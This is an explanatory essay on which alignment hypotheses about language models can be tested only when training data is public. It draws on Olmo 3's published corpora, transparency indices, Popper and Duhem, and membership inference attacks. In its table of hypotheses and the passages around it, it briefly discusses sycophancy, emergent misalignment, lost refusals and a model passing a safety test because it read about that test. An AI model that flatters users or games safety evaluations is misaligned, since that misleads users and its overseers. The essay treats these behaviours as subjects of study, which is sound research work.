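# Alignment hypotheses that can be tested only when training data is public

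## Training corpora, training stages and what developers publish

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To train one, a developer feeds it a passage, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of a word) with the token that follows, and slightly adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, to make the right token more likely. Modern models have billions of parameters and are trained on trillions of tokens. The training corpus is all the text the developer uses, at every stage of training.

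Alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Many of its claims are about the training corpus, such as the claim that a model recited a passage from memory or that it learned to misbehave from stories about dangerous AI. Outsiders have a hard time disproving such claims without access to the corpus, which they lack for most leading models.

### The stages of training

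Developers train models in stages, and the text changes greatly from one stage to the next. Olmo 3 is a convenient example because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published the data for every stage. It comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The figures here come from the technical report, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes the whole process. Ai2 calls the base model's training data Dolma 3 and the data for later stages Dolci. The later rows of the table are for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length before it answers.

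| Stage | Dataset | Size | What the text looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.9 trillion tokens (the 32B model stopped at 5.5 trillion) | Web pages, academic PDFs, code |
| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens | Selected web text, worked maths, code, questions and answers |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion tokens (7B) or 100 billion (32B) | Long documents plus midtraining data |
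| Supervised fine-tuning | Dolci Think SFT | About 2.25 million examples | Prompts with full responses |
| Preference training | Dolci Think DPO | 200,000 prompts | A better and a worse response to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL | 750 training steps, later 2,300 (32B) | Prompts with a way to score the response |

About three quarters of the pretraining data is web pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Academic PDFs make up 13.6% and code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together supply 0.04%.

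Ettinger and colleagues started from 252.6 billion web documents. Filtering out spam, adult sites, non-English text and similar material reduced these to 38.8 billion, and removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. The team then sorted the remaining documents by topic and by an automatic quality score, and deliberately reintroduced some repetition. In one example they give, the bottom 40% of documents by quality is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. The pool of text that a developer collects (about 9 trillion tokens in this case) therefore differs from the mix that the model trains on, and Ai2 released both.

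Midtraining is a late, shorter stage of pretraining on selected higher-quality data. It accounts for under 2% of Olmo 3's tokens, and its data is quite different from the rest, with only about a third coming from web pages and PDFs. Ettinger and colleagues label more than half of it synthetic, meaning that a language model or a script wrote or rewrote the text. This includes maths problems with solutions, multiple-choice questions made from Reddit threads, and Python code tidied up by a model. About 6% of the midtraining data is instructions with responses, and about 8% is "thinking traces", the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. OpenAI's closed models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote some of those traces.

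A short extension stage on long documents then raises the amount of text Olmo 3 can handle at once from about 8,000 tokens to about 65,000. The result is a base model, one that has not yet had any training to act as an assistant. But it has already trained on a fair amount of assistant-style text, so a behaviour it shows could come from that text rather than from the open web.

Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts paired with the responses the developer wants. Mathematics, science and code supply about 72% of the SFT examples for Olmo 3's 32B Think model. About 86,000 prompts, or just under 4%, concern safety, including attempts to talk a model into harmful answers, and 290 concern Olmo's identity. Other models wrote the responses, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. The team removed responses that mentioned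 other developers and reasoning that leaned too heavily on Chinese political values, among other things. Anyone can read what R1 wrote for Olmo 3, but DeepSeek has not published R1's training data.

Preference training uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the weights to make the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The word "preference" is slightly misleading here, since no person compared the two. For each prompt, Ettinger and colleagues took the better response from a capable model, Qwen 3 32B, and the worse one from a much smaller model in the same family, Qwen 3 0.6B. They had found that more SFT on the capable model's responses made Olmo 3 worse, but that it could still learn from the contrast between the two models' responses. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the version that answers without long reasoning,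 they added pairs judged by a language model and multi-turn conversations.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with checkable answers. The developer supplies prompts and a way to score responses, such as running code against tests or comparing a final answer with the known one. The model writes responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Where no such check existed, Olmo 3's developers had another language model score the responses. The model learns from text it generates during the run, so a published dataset for this stage consists mostly of prompts and answers to check against.

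### Four levels of release

Developers differ widely in how much they publish. Their releases can be grouped into four levels: outputs only, the weights, the weights with checkpoints (saved copies of the model from different points in training), and everything including the training data.

If a model is released with outputs only, the public can send it prompts and read its responses. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) observe in *Apertus 1.5* that the most capable models are in this group. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) sorted the flagship models of 13 companies for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* and put Anthropic's Claude 4, Google's Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3 in this group.

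An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and train further, but its training data is not public. Examples include Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) describes another open-weight model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, as a challenger to the best frontier models.

Few developers publish a series of checkpoints without the training data, probably because those willing to publish the checkpoints tend to be willing to publish the data too. Many developers do release the base model alongside the finished assistant, which is more limited but lets outsiders compare the model before and after post-training. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model R1 was trained from, but Alibaba did not release the base model for Qwen 3 32B.

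A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3 qualifies, but Ettinger and colleagues call its released data mixes reconstructions of what the training runs sampled. The mixes contain every token the runs used, but they include any document that contributed at least one token, so the model may not have trained on all of a listed document. The larger model has its own pretraining set. The European Open Source AI Index, a database that tracks how open AI models are, links to a 5.5-trillion-token mix for it and to separate datasets for the later stages.

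With all this, an outsider can read the corpus, or change it and retrain a model. Retraining costs far more than reading. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32B Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. For people with smaller budgets, Ai2 released samples of 150 billion pretraining tokens and 10 billion midtraining tokens.

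The other large fully open project is Apertus, led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. Its first version, from September 2025, comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, a year later, the team continued pretraining the small model on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion more, and added images and audio. Xu and colleagues released checkpoints from the post-training stages, the SFT mixture, the preference pairs and a list of the training datasets with versions and licences. They also published the charter of principles that guided the alignment stages, so outsiders can compare the developers' aims with the data they used in those stages.

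Hugging Face's SmolLM3 is much smaller, at 3 billion parameters. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) counts it among earlier fully open releases. Ettinger and colleagues note that its post-training had no reinforcement learning stage, so it is less useful for questions about that stage. Instella-MoE appeared in September 2026, runs on AMD's chips and has checkpoints from every major stage. Ai2 (2026) has also added Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models are becoming rarer as costs rise, and that they still trail open-weight models in capability.

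Some teams also release the order of the training data. *SwaFlow* (2026) presents a suite of experimental language models trained on Dolma 3 Mix, with code that regenerates the data used at any training step. Researchers can then work out which documents a model had trained on by a given checkpoint and which were still to come. Dolma 3's licence allows other projects to train on the data if they give credit.

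*Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes Pythia, a family of 16 models that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2023. The models were all trained on the same data in the same order, using an 825 GiB public corpus called the Pile. The Common Pile is its successor.

### Open in one stage, closed in another

A developer can publish the data for one stage of training and have nothing to publish for another. Ai2's Tülu 3 is the clearest case. Ai2 released the post-training data, so anyone can read the prompts and responses that turned the model into an assistant. But Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1, and Meta has not published Llama 3.1's pretraining data. Someone who wants to know whether a habit of Tülu 3's came from its fine-tuning examples can look through those examples. If nothing turns up, the search ends at Llama. (Some of the same Tülu 3 data went into Olmo 3's midtraining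 mix, about 1.1 billion tokens of it, and there the rest of the corpus is available too.)

*Assessing data transparency* (Blankvoort, 2026), a guide to the European Open Source AI Index, says that models often combine public fine-tuning data with proprietary pretraining data. The index therefore rates the two separately. Blankvoort adds that if a developer builds on a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, every dataset in the chain has to be public before the fine-tuning data counts as open, and that claims of full openness often overlook some of these datasets.

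"Disclosing the data" can also mean several things. Blankvoort distinguishes a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset, and says that few developers provide all four. The index accepts any one of them. That is defensible for an index that serves many kinds of reader, including people who mainly want to check copyright, but it is too generous for alignment research. From a list of sources, a researcher can learn that a model was trained on web pages and GitHub code, but can't search the data for a particular test question or count how many stories about rogue AI it contains.

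### How much the leading companies disclose

Wan and colleagues scored their 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using the flagship model each company had in May 2025. Five of the indicators concern the properties of the training data:

- its size
- its mix of languages
- its mix of subject areas
- whether any third party has direct access to it
- whether the company describes it well enough for an outsider to replicate it

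The average score on these five indicators was 15%, the lowest of any area in the index. Eight of the 13 companies met none of them: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta disclosed only the size of their data. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, met two. Only IBM met all five, which still falls short of a fully open release because the access indicator covers access by a third party, not by the public.

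Companies did a little better on how they acquire their data, averaging 31%. None adequately reported how much their training data overlaps with the tests they publish scores on.

The average score over all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. That comparison calls for caution, because Wan and colleagues replaced more than half of the indicators between the two editions and made several others stricter. The finding about data is more reliable, since companies also scored poorly on data in 2023 and 2024. Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as one reason for companies to keep quiet about their data.

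Publishing weights does not seem to change this much. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the same exercise, reports that the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones overall, but that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta ranked in the bottom half. These three companies make the open-weight models that outside researchers are most likely to have on their own machines. The index excludes nonprofit and academic developers, so neither Ai2 nor the Swiss team behind Apertus appears in it.

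## When testing a claim about a model requires its training data

Most leading companies keep their training data private, but outsiders can still test many claims about their models. Anyone who can send a model prompts can check whether it flatters its users. It is much harder to check from outside whether the model learned to do this from a particular set of conversations. The difference depends on what has to be true before an observation can count against a hypothesis, which philosophers of science have studied for over a century.

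### Falsifiability and auxiliary assumptions

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would refute it. Karl Popper proposed this as the mark of empirical science in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, the opening chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*. For example, a dry day would refute "It will rain here tomorrow", but no weather could refute "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow". Popper chose refutation over proof because observations can disprove a general law but can't prove it. A single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans could prove.

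Popper (1957), in *Science*, described the contrast that led to this view. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars close to the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. Astronomers looked for this shift in 1919, and finding none would have been strong evidence against the theory. That same year, Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler used the theory to explain the case without having seen the child. Popper thought that Adler's theory could explain a man who drowns a child just as easily as a man who dies trying to save one, and no case is evidence for a theory that fits every possible case.

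A hypothesis rarely predicts anything alone. Duhem made this point about physics in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, using an experiment on the speed of light. Newton had proposed that light consists of tiny projectiles, and the theory built on this idea implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem denied that this refuted the projectile hypothesis, because the prediction also relied on assumptions about how water acts on the projectiles. The experiment showed that at least one proposition in the group was wrong, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". Philosophers call the extra propositions auxiliary assumptions, and they call the difficulty of locating the error the Duhem-Quine problem, since W. V. O. Quine later extended it from physics to all knowledge.

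Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes the right response to a failed prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases from astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit, but this didn't work, and the orbit remained unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

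A claim about what a model's corpus contains can be an auxiliary assumption too. Suppose someone proposes that stories about dangerous AI teach models to misbehave. We can't predict anything about a particular model from this hypothesis unless we also assume that the model's corpus contained such stories. Like Adler, a supporter can then explain either result, by saying that the stories must have been in the corpus if the model misbehaves, or that the developer must have filtered them out if it behaves well.

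Popper knew that people can always rescue a theory like this, and thought that doing so lowered its scientific standing. But he allowed changes to auxiliary assumptions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, such changes had to aim at new predictions that could turn out false. "The developer filtered the stories out" is a prediction of this kind. Outsiders know what to look for, but they can check only if the corpus is published.

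### Untestable in principle, or only by outsiders

Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that prominent claims that language models reason their way to new discoveries are unscientific by Popper's standard, because the training data is hidden. A proof that looks new may come from reasoning, or the model may be reproducing someone else's work without credit. Mossel's test is whether the training data contains a near-duplicate, but outsiders cannot search the data of the major commercial models.

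Mossel is right about the access, but "unfalsifiable" is too strong. Popper meant falsifiability as a purely logical property. In a passage that iamfilos quotes in *Notes on Popper's Realism and The Aim Of Science*, he requires only that some possible observation would contradict the statement. The claim that a model's proof is original meets this requirement, since an earlier copy of the proof in the corpus would contradict it. Outsiders can't test the claim, but the developer can search the corpus and could let everyone else search it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia similarly distinguishes questions that present evidence leaves open from questions that all possible evidence would leave open. Most questions about hidden corpora are of the first kind.

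Mossel ties refutability to disclosure because other people need to be able to repeat the work. If only a company can check a claim about its own model, everyone else has to trust the company, which may have a commercial interest in the answer. A claim can therefore be testable for some people but not for others. *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability I* (Lutz, 2011) criticizes the philosopher Elliott Sober's definition of testability partly because it leaves no room for a claim that some people have good reason to believe and others do not.

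Outsiders can sometimes work out what a hidden corpus contains or lacks. A model can't have trained on a test that someone wrote after the developer released its weights. And if a famous mathematical problem was open until a model solved it, the training data is very unlikely to have contained a complete solution that nobody had noticed. Mossel's worry about copying is more serious for obscure results, which an expert could easily have missed.

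### A worked example

Evidence about language models is usually a matter of degree. Elliott Sober (2004), in *Likelihood, Model Selection, and the Duhem-Quine Problem*, measures the strength of evidence with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio compares two hypotheses by dividing the probability of the observation under one by its probability under the other. A ratio of 10 means that the observation favours the first hypothesis ten to one, and a ratio of 1 means that it favours neither.

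Let C be some kind of text, such as stories about dangerous AI. Hypothesis H is that a certain behaviour appears 90% of the time if C was in the training data and 10% of the time if it was not. The rival hypothesis, R, is that the behaviour appears 50% of the time either way. These percentages are invented, and real hypotheses about training data are seldom this precise. A researcher tests a model and observes the behaviour.

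If p is the probability that C was in the data, the probability of the behaviour under H is an average of the two cases:

0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

Under R it is 0.5 whatever p is. Dividing one by the other gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2 + 1.6p.

| Probability that C was in the data | Probability of the behaviour under H | Probability under R | Likelihood ratio of H to R |
|---|---|---|---|
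| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 1.72 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 1.8 |

If C was certainly absent, the behaviour counts five to one against H, a ratio of 0.2. If C is as likely to have been present as absent, the ratio is 1, and the behaviour is not evidence for or against H. If the behaviour had not appeared, that would not have been evidence either, so in this case nothing the model does can bear on H. Searching the corpus would be very informative, because it would move the ratio to either 0.2 or 1.8.

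Searching the training data adds little when C is almost certainly there. For text as common as stories about dangerous AI, a probability of 0.95 may be too low if the model was trained on a large part of the web. Finding the stories would raise the ratio only from 1.72 to 1.8. Finding none is unlikely, but it would count against H. The practical way to test H is to retrain the model without C. The behaviour would then have a 10% chance of appearing under H and still 50% under R. If it appears, that favours R over H by five to one.

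If the behaviour disappears, the ratio from that run is only 1.8, which is weak support for H. But if five models trained without C all lack the behaviour, and the runs are independent, the combined ratio is 1.8 to the fifth power, or about 19 to 1 in favour of H. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends repeating a training run with different random seeds, which vary the chance elements of training, to support stronger conclusions.

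The same arithmetic shows what goes wrong when people decide what was in a corpus after seeing how the model behaves. A supporter of H assumes that C was present if the behaviour appears and absent if it does not. Either way, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.5, so H gains a factor of 1.8. After ten models, the evidence would seem to favour H by about 357 to 1, whatever the models had done.

Being unsure of an auxiliary assumption does not always matter. In Sober's main example, a man called Newman tests positive for tuberculosis, and nobody knows which of two companies made the test kit. With one company's kit, a positive result is about 499 times as probable if Newman has the disease as if he does not. With the other, it is 198 times as probable. Either way the result points strongly to tuberculosis, so the doctor does not need to know who made the kit. In the example about C, by contrast,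 the evidence favours H if the text was present and R if it was absent. This suggests that a claim about a closed model can be tested without the corpus if the evidence would point the same way whatever the corpus contained.

Sober is wary of averaging over an uncertain assumption, as the middle rows of the table do, because the probabilities are often hard to interpret as more than personal opinion. That objection is fair here, since the text either was in the data or was not, and p measures only how unsure somebody is. A researcher who sets p at 0.2 gets a ratio of 0.52, and one who sets it at 0.8 gets 1.48, so they disagree about which hypothesis the same behaviour supports. Checking the corpus would resolve this disagreement, but running more tests on the same model would not.

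### Five kinds of claim

How much access a test needs depends on the claim. A model's outputs can be enough to test claims only about how it behaves. If a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice once, that proves it can. General conclusions from outputs are less secure because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, companies change their products and withdraw old versions. One study they cite tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on recognizing prime numbers in March 2023 and again in June, and found that accuracy shifted by as much as 60%. Neither of those versions of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can repeat the GPT-3.5 tests.

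A chatbot can combine a language model with a hidden system prompt (instructions the company places before the user's message), filters and web search. Outsiders cannot tell which part produced a given response. With an open-weight model, they can run the language model alone, keep the version fixed and see the probability of every possible next token. Michaelov and colleagues consider this enough to measure and compare how models behave, but add that studying the effect of training data often also requires the data, checkpoints, or both.

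Claims about training data come in several kinds.

**Membership claims** are about whether a given text was in the training corpus. Refuting the claim that it was requires searching the whole corpus and not finding the text, which is possible because the corpus is finite. Outputs are little help, since a model may never repeat a text it was trained on. Researchers with the weights can try to infer membership from the probability the model gives the text, but this statistical evidence can be wrong.

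**Absence claims** are the negative form of membership claims, and one copy of the text in the training data refutes them. Outputs are more useful here, because a model that produces a long, distinctive passage word for word very probably trained on it. With a closed product, though, the passage could have come from a web search the product had just run. Even with the corpus, an absence claim is harder to confirm than to refute. Mossel notes that the data may contain the same discovery in another formulation or language, which a search for exact words would miss.

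**Frequency claims** are about how often a text appears in the training data, or how a model's behaviour changes with the number of copies. Testing them requires a searchable copy of the mix the model trained on. The pool of text a developer collects is not enough, because developers repeat some documents and drop others when they make the mix.

**Origin claims** attribute a behaviour to a stage of training or a kind of data. Checkpoints from before and after a stage are often enough to test a claim about that stage. For example, if the behaviour was just as strong before preference training, preference training did not create it. Searching the corpus can refute a claim about a kind of data if no such data is there. If the data is there, the search shows only that the model could have learned the behaviour from it.

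**Counterfactual claims** are about what a model would have done if it had trained on different text. Testing them requires retraining. In an insertion experiment, researchers add chosen texts to a corpus, train a model on it and measure what changes. In an ablation, they remove part of the corpus and retrain. Most origin claims about data imply a counterfactual claim. For example, saying that a model flatters people because of a certain dataset roughly means that it would flatter them less if it had not trained on that dataset.

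Researchers can search a training corpus without having the model's weights, or train an open-weight model further without seeing its corpus. Insertion is easier than ablation because anyone with enough computing power can add new training data to an open-weight model, but they cannot remove a document from pretraining that has already happened.

### Fourteen hypotheses and what would refute them

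The table below applies this to 14 hypotheses about four topics. The first is memorization, in which a model retains training text closely enough to reproduce it. The second is contamination, the presence of test material, or its equivalent, in training data. The third is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or yield to a user without good reason.

The last topic is misbehaviour, including emergent misalignment and lost refusals. Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. Lost refusals occur when a model stops refusing some kind of harmful request after further training.

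| Hypothesis | What would refute it | Least access needed | Whose corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model recited this passage from its training data | A full search finds no copy or near-copy | Corpus search | The model's own |
| The model never trained on this text | A search finds the text | Corpus search | The model's own |
| Models recite a passage more often when the data has more copies of it | Passages with many copies come out no more often than passages with one | Outputs and corpus search | Any open corpus |
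| Models can recite text they never saw | Every recited passage turns out to be in the corpus (strong evidence, but not final) | Outputs and corpus search | Any open corpus |
| Test items were in the model's data | A full search, including for reworded items, finds none | Corpus search | The model's own |
| Training on the test items raised the model's score by 10 points | A version trained without them scores about the same | Retraining | The model's own |
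| Gains from reinforcement learning are recalled answers | The gains are just as large on questions written after the model's release | Checkpoints from before and after that stage | None, if there are new questions |
| The model does well on a safety test because it read about the test | The data has no text about the test, or a version trained without that text does just as well | Corpus search, then retraining if the text is there | The model's own |
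| Preference training creates sycophancy | The model is just as sycophantic before that stage | Checkpoints from before and after that stage | None |
| Sycophancy is inherited from pretraining | The base model shows none | Weights of the base model | None |
| A named dataset raises sycophancy | Models trained with and without it are equally sycophantic | Retraining of one stage | Only the named dataset |
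| Stories about bad AI make models misbehave | Models trained with many such stories and with none behave alike | Retraining | Any open corpus |
| Emergent misalignment draws on characters in pretraining text | Models pretrained without such characters become just as misaligned | Retraining, including pretraining | Any open corpus |
| A lost refusal comes from identifiable preference pairs | The model loses the refusal even when trained without those pairs | Retraining of one stage | The model's own preference data |

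Testing a hypothesis about one model's history requires that model's training data. If researchers find a test question in Olmo 3's corpus, they learn something about Olmo 3 but not whether GPT-6 trained on the same question. Testing a hypothesis about how a kind of text affects models in general requires only an open corpus to experiment on. Many claims in alignment research can be read either way. For example, researchers can test whether stories about bad AI make models misbehave in general without help from any of the leading companies. If they want to know whether such stories made a particular model misbehave and its corpus is hidden, a general result can make that explanation more plausible, but outsiders can't run the ablation that would test it directly.

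Testing the two broad claims about sycophancy doesn't require the training data, because they are about which stage of training makes a model sycophantic. Outsiders can test them if the developer releases the base model and the checkpoints from just before and after preference training. This works less well if the base model has already trained on assistant-style text, as Olmo 3's has. A checkpoint from before midtraining would help separate the effect of that text from that of the open web, but researchers would need the data to find out which documents were responsible. Both claims can also be partly true. If a base model is somewhat sycophantic and preference training makes it more so, the evidence refutes only the extreme version of each claim.

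The hypothesis that models can recite text they never saw differs from the others in that one genuine example would prove it, but no number of failures to find one would disprove it. Showing that an example is genuine requires showing that the text was not in the training corpus. Without a searchable corpus, a sceptic can always answer that the model must have seen the text somewhere.

Some expensive retraining experiments may be unnecessary. If a model behaves well on a safety test and its corpus contains nothing about the test, training on descriptions of the test can't explain the behavior. Sometimes the dates alone settle this, because the developer finished training the model before anyone had published the test. Researchers need to retrain only if they find such text in the corpus, and then they face Duhem's problem again. If a model trained without the text still behaves well, the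 text may not have mattered, or the filter may have missed a paraphrase of it. With access to the corpus, they can at least search for the paraphrase.

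## Memorization: what was in the data and what was not

Researchers have known since at least 2021 that language models can recite parts of their training data. But "memorization" can mean several things, and some are much harder to establish without the training corpus.

### Three definitions

**Verbatim extraction** is the most familiar test of memorization. A tester takes a passage of, say, 50 tokens, gives the model the first 25 and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 25. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) calls an exact match a completion, and counts it as an extraction only if the passage was also in the training data. Anyone who can prompt a model can look for completions, but confirming an extraction requires searching the corpus.

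**Counterfactual memorization** is the difference between how well a model predicts a text after training on it and how well it would predict the text without training on it. This distinguishes memorizing a text from being able to predict it anyway. A model can continue a list of the days of the week whether or not it trained on a particular calendar, so its counterfactual memorization of that calendar is close to zero. Measuring this requires two training runs that differ only in whether they include the text, so researchers need the rest of the corpus and enough computing power to train on it.

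Under **membership by shared word sequences**, a text is in the corpus if the two share at least one n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens, for some chosen n. If someone changes the 26th token of a 50-token passage from the corpus, the altered passage still shares a run of 25 tokens with the original, so it is a member if n is 25 but not if n is 50. There is no agreed value of n. According to Liu and colleagues, Llama 3's developers looked for shared runs of 8 tokens, while OpenAI looked for 50 shared characters for GPT-4. Every version of this test requires a searchable copy of the whole corpus.

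### How membership inference works

Someone without the corpus can try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text. Researchers call attempts to do this membership inference attacks, because they first studied them as a threat to privacy. In an early example, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues attacked classifiers built with commercial services from Google and Amazon (*Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, 2016). One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records.

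The strongest attacks on language models rely on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the tokens of a text. Training on a text lowers its loss. But some texts, such as software licences, have a low loss anyway because they are easy to predict. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used an attack called LiRA, which corrects for this:

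1. Compute the target model's loss on the text.
2. Train many reference models on similar data, some with the text and some without it.
3. Compute the loss of each reference model on the text.
4. Divide the probability of the target's loss among models that trained on the text by its probability among models that did not.
5. Call the text a member if this ratio is above a chosen threshold.

Attacks that need less compute skip the reference models. They use the loss alone or correct for difficulty more roughly, for example by checking how well the text compresses.

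The true positive rate is the share of members that an attack flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both. Researchers compare attacks across all thresholds using the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

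### Why outsiders cannot check the error rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the company that trained a large commercial model can measure the false positive rate of an attack on it. An outsider would have to train the same model several times on everything except the text in question, and see how often the attack still flagged that text. Outsiders don't know what else was in the training data, and they couldn't afford the training. Without the false positive rate, they can't calculate the likelihood ratio of a positive result, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, so they can't say how strong the evidence is.

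The usual workaround is to measure false positives on texts from after the developer stopped collecting data. These texts are certainly absent from the corpus, but they also differ from older texts in other ways. WikiMIA, for example, is a benchmark that uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, far better than the best attack proposed on the benchmark. The classifier used only which words an article contained and had no access to any language model. An attack can therefore score well on WikiMIA just by telling old articles from new ones.

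Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff date makes the two groups more alike. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a developer may have collected a source long before the official cutoff, in which case neither group is in the data.

Another proposed test of whether a model trained on a published text is to compare the text with drafts that the author never published. Zhang and colleagues object with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because reviews, Wikipedia pages and fan sites use the name. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the model had trained on the books.

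Some methods work if the owner of the text plans ahead. A news publisher could add a random nine-digit number to each article. If a model assigns the real number a higher probability than 99% of the alternatives, the chance of a false accusation is at most 1%, whatever else the corpus contains. This holds only if the publisher chose the number at random and it did not influence anything else in the corpus. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words, works in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction of a long, distinctive passage as evidence of training. These methods can show that a model trained on a text but cannot show that it did not, since a model may not retain the number. Random numbers and watermarks also cannot help with text that is already online.

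### Attacks on models with known training data

With a fully open model, researchers can check which texts were in the corpus and which were not. They can therefore test attacks that try to detect whether a model was trained on a given text, and these attacks have mostly done poorly. Because EleutherAI shuffled Pythia's training data, Wang and colleagues could choose one checkpoint and use texts from before it as members and texts from after it as non-members. Six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is no better than guessing.

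*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) got somewhat better results on OLMo 2, the fully open predecessor of Olmo 3. The best of the 18 attacks tested averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of the simplest, which adjusts the loss for how well the text compresses, reached 0.78 on midtraining data but only 0.59 on pretraining data. Shi and colleagues attribute the difference to the type of data, since the attacks did best on curated maths problems. From their non-members, they had discarded any text that had 20% or more of its 13-token sequences in the full training corpus.

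These attacks might have failed because they used too little compute. Hayes and colleagues therefore trained over 4,000 models, with up to about 1 billion parameters, and used 128 reference models per attack. Under typical training conditions the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was 0.55. In one test, half of the candidate texts were in the training data, but 287 of the 1,000 highest-scoring texts were not. The researchers could not extract any of the other 713 in practice, so an attack can sometimes detect that a text was in the training data even if the model will almost never reproduce it. The easiest of these to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

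Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) report the most informative experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran the midtraining of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with the same text in the same order, but replaced about 0.2% of it with documents of their own. They had sorted these documents into 7,814 pairs, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. They then compared their model with Ai2's original, which had trained on none of these documents. This comparison measures something very close to counterfactual memorization.

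The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents. Banaei and colleagues inserted one document from each pair into the training data once. To check that the documents were new to the model, they had searched all of the pretraining and midtraining data for overlaps of 40 words or more. In 85.4% of the pairs, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner, so a single exposure does have a measurable effect. But documents vary so much that this effect rarely shows whether a particular document was inserted. The attack had an AUC of 0.767 and detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined version detected 8.8%. Attacks that used no comparison model had AUCs below 0.57.

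When few of the candidate documents were in the training data, an attack with a 1% false positive rate can still be wrong about most of the documents it flags. Suppose an investigator runs this attack on 100,000 documents, of which 200 were in the training data. The attack flags about 8 of those 200 and 998 (1%) of the other 99,800, so over 99% of the documents it flags were not in the training data.

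| Members among 100,000 documents | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (0.2%) | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5,000 (5%) | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50,000 (50%) | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

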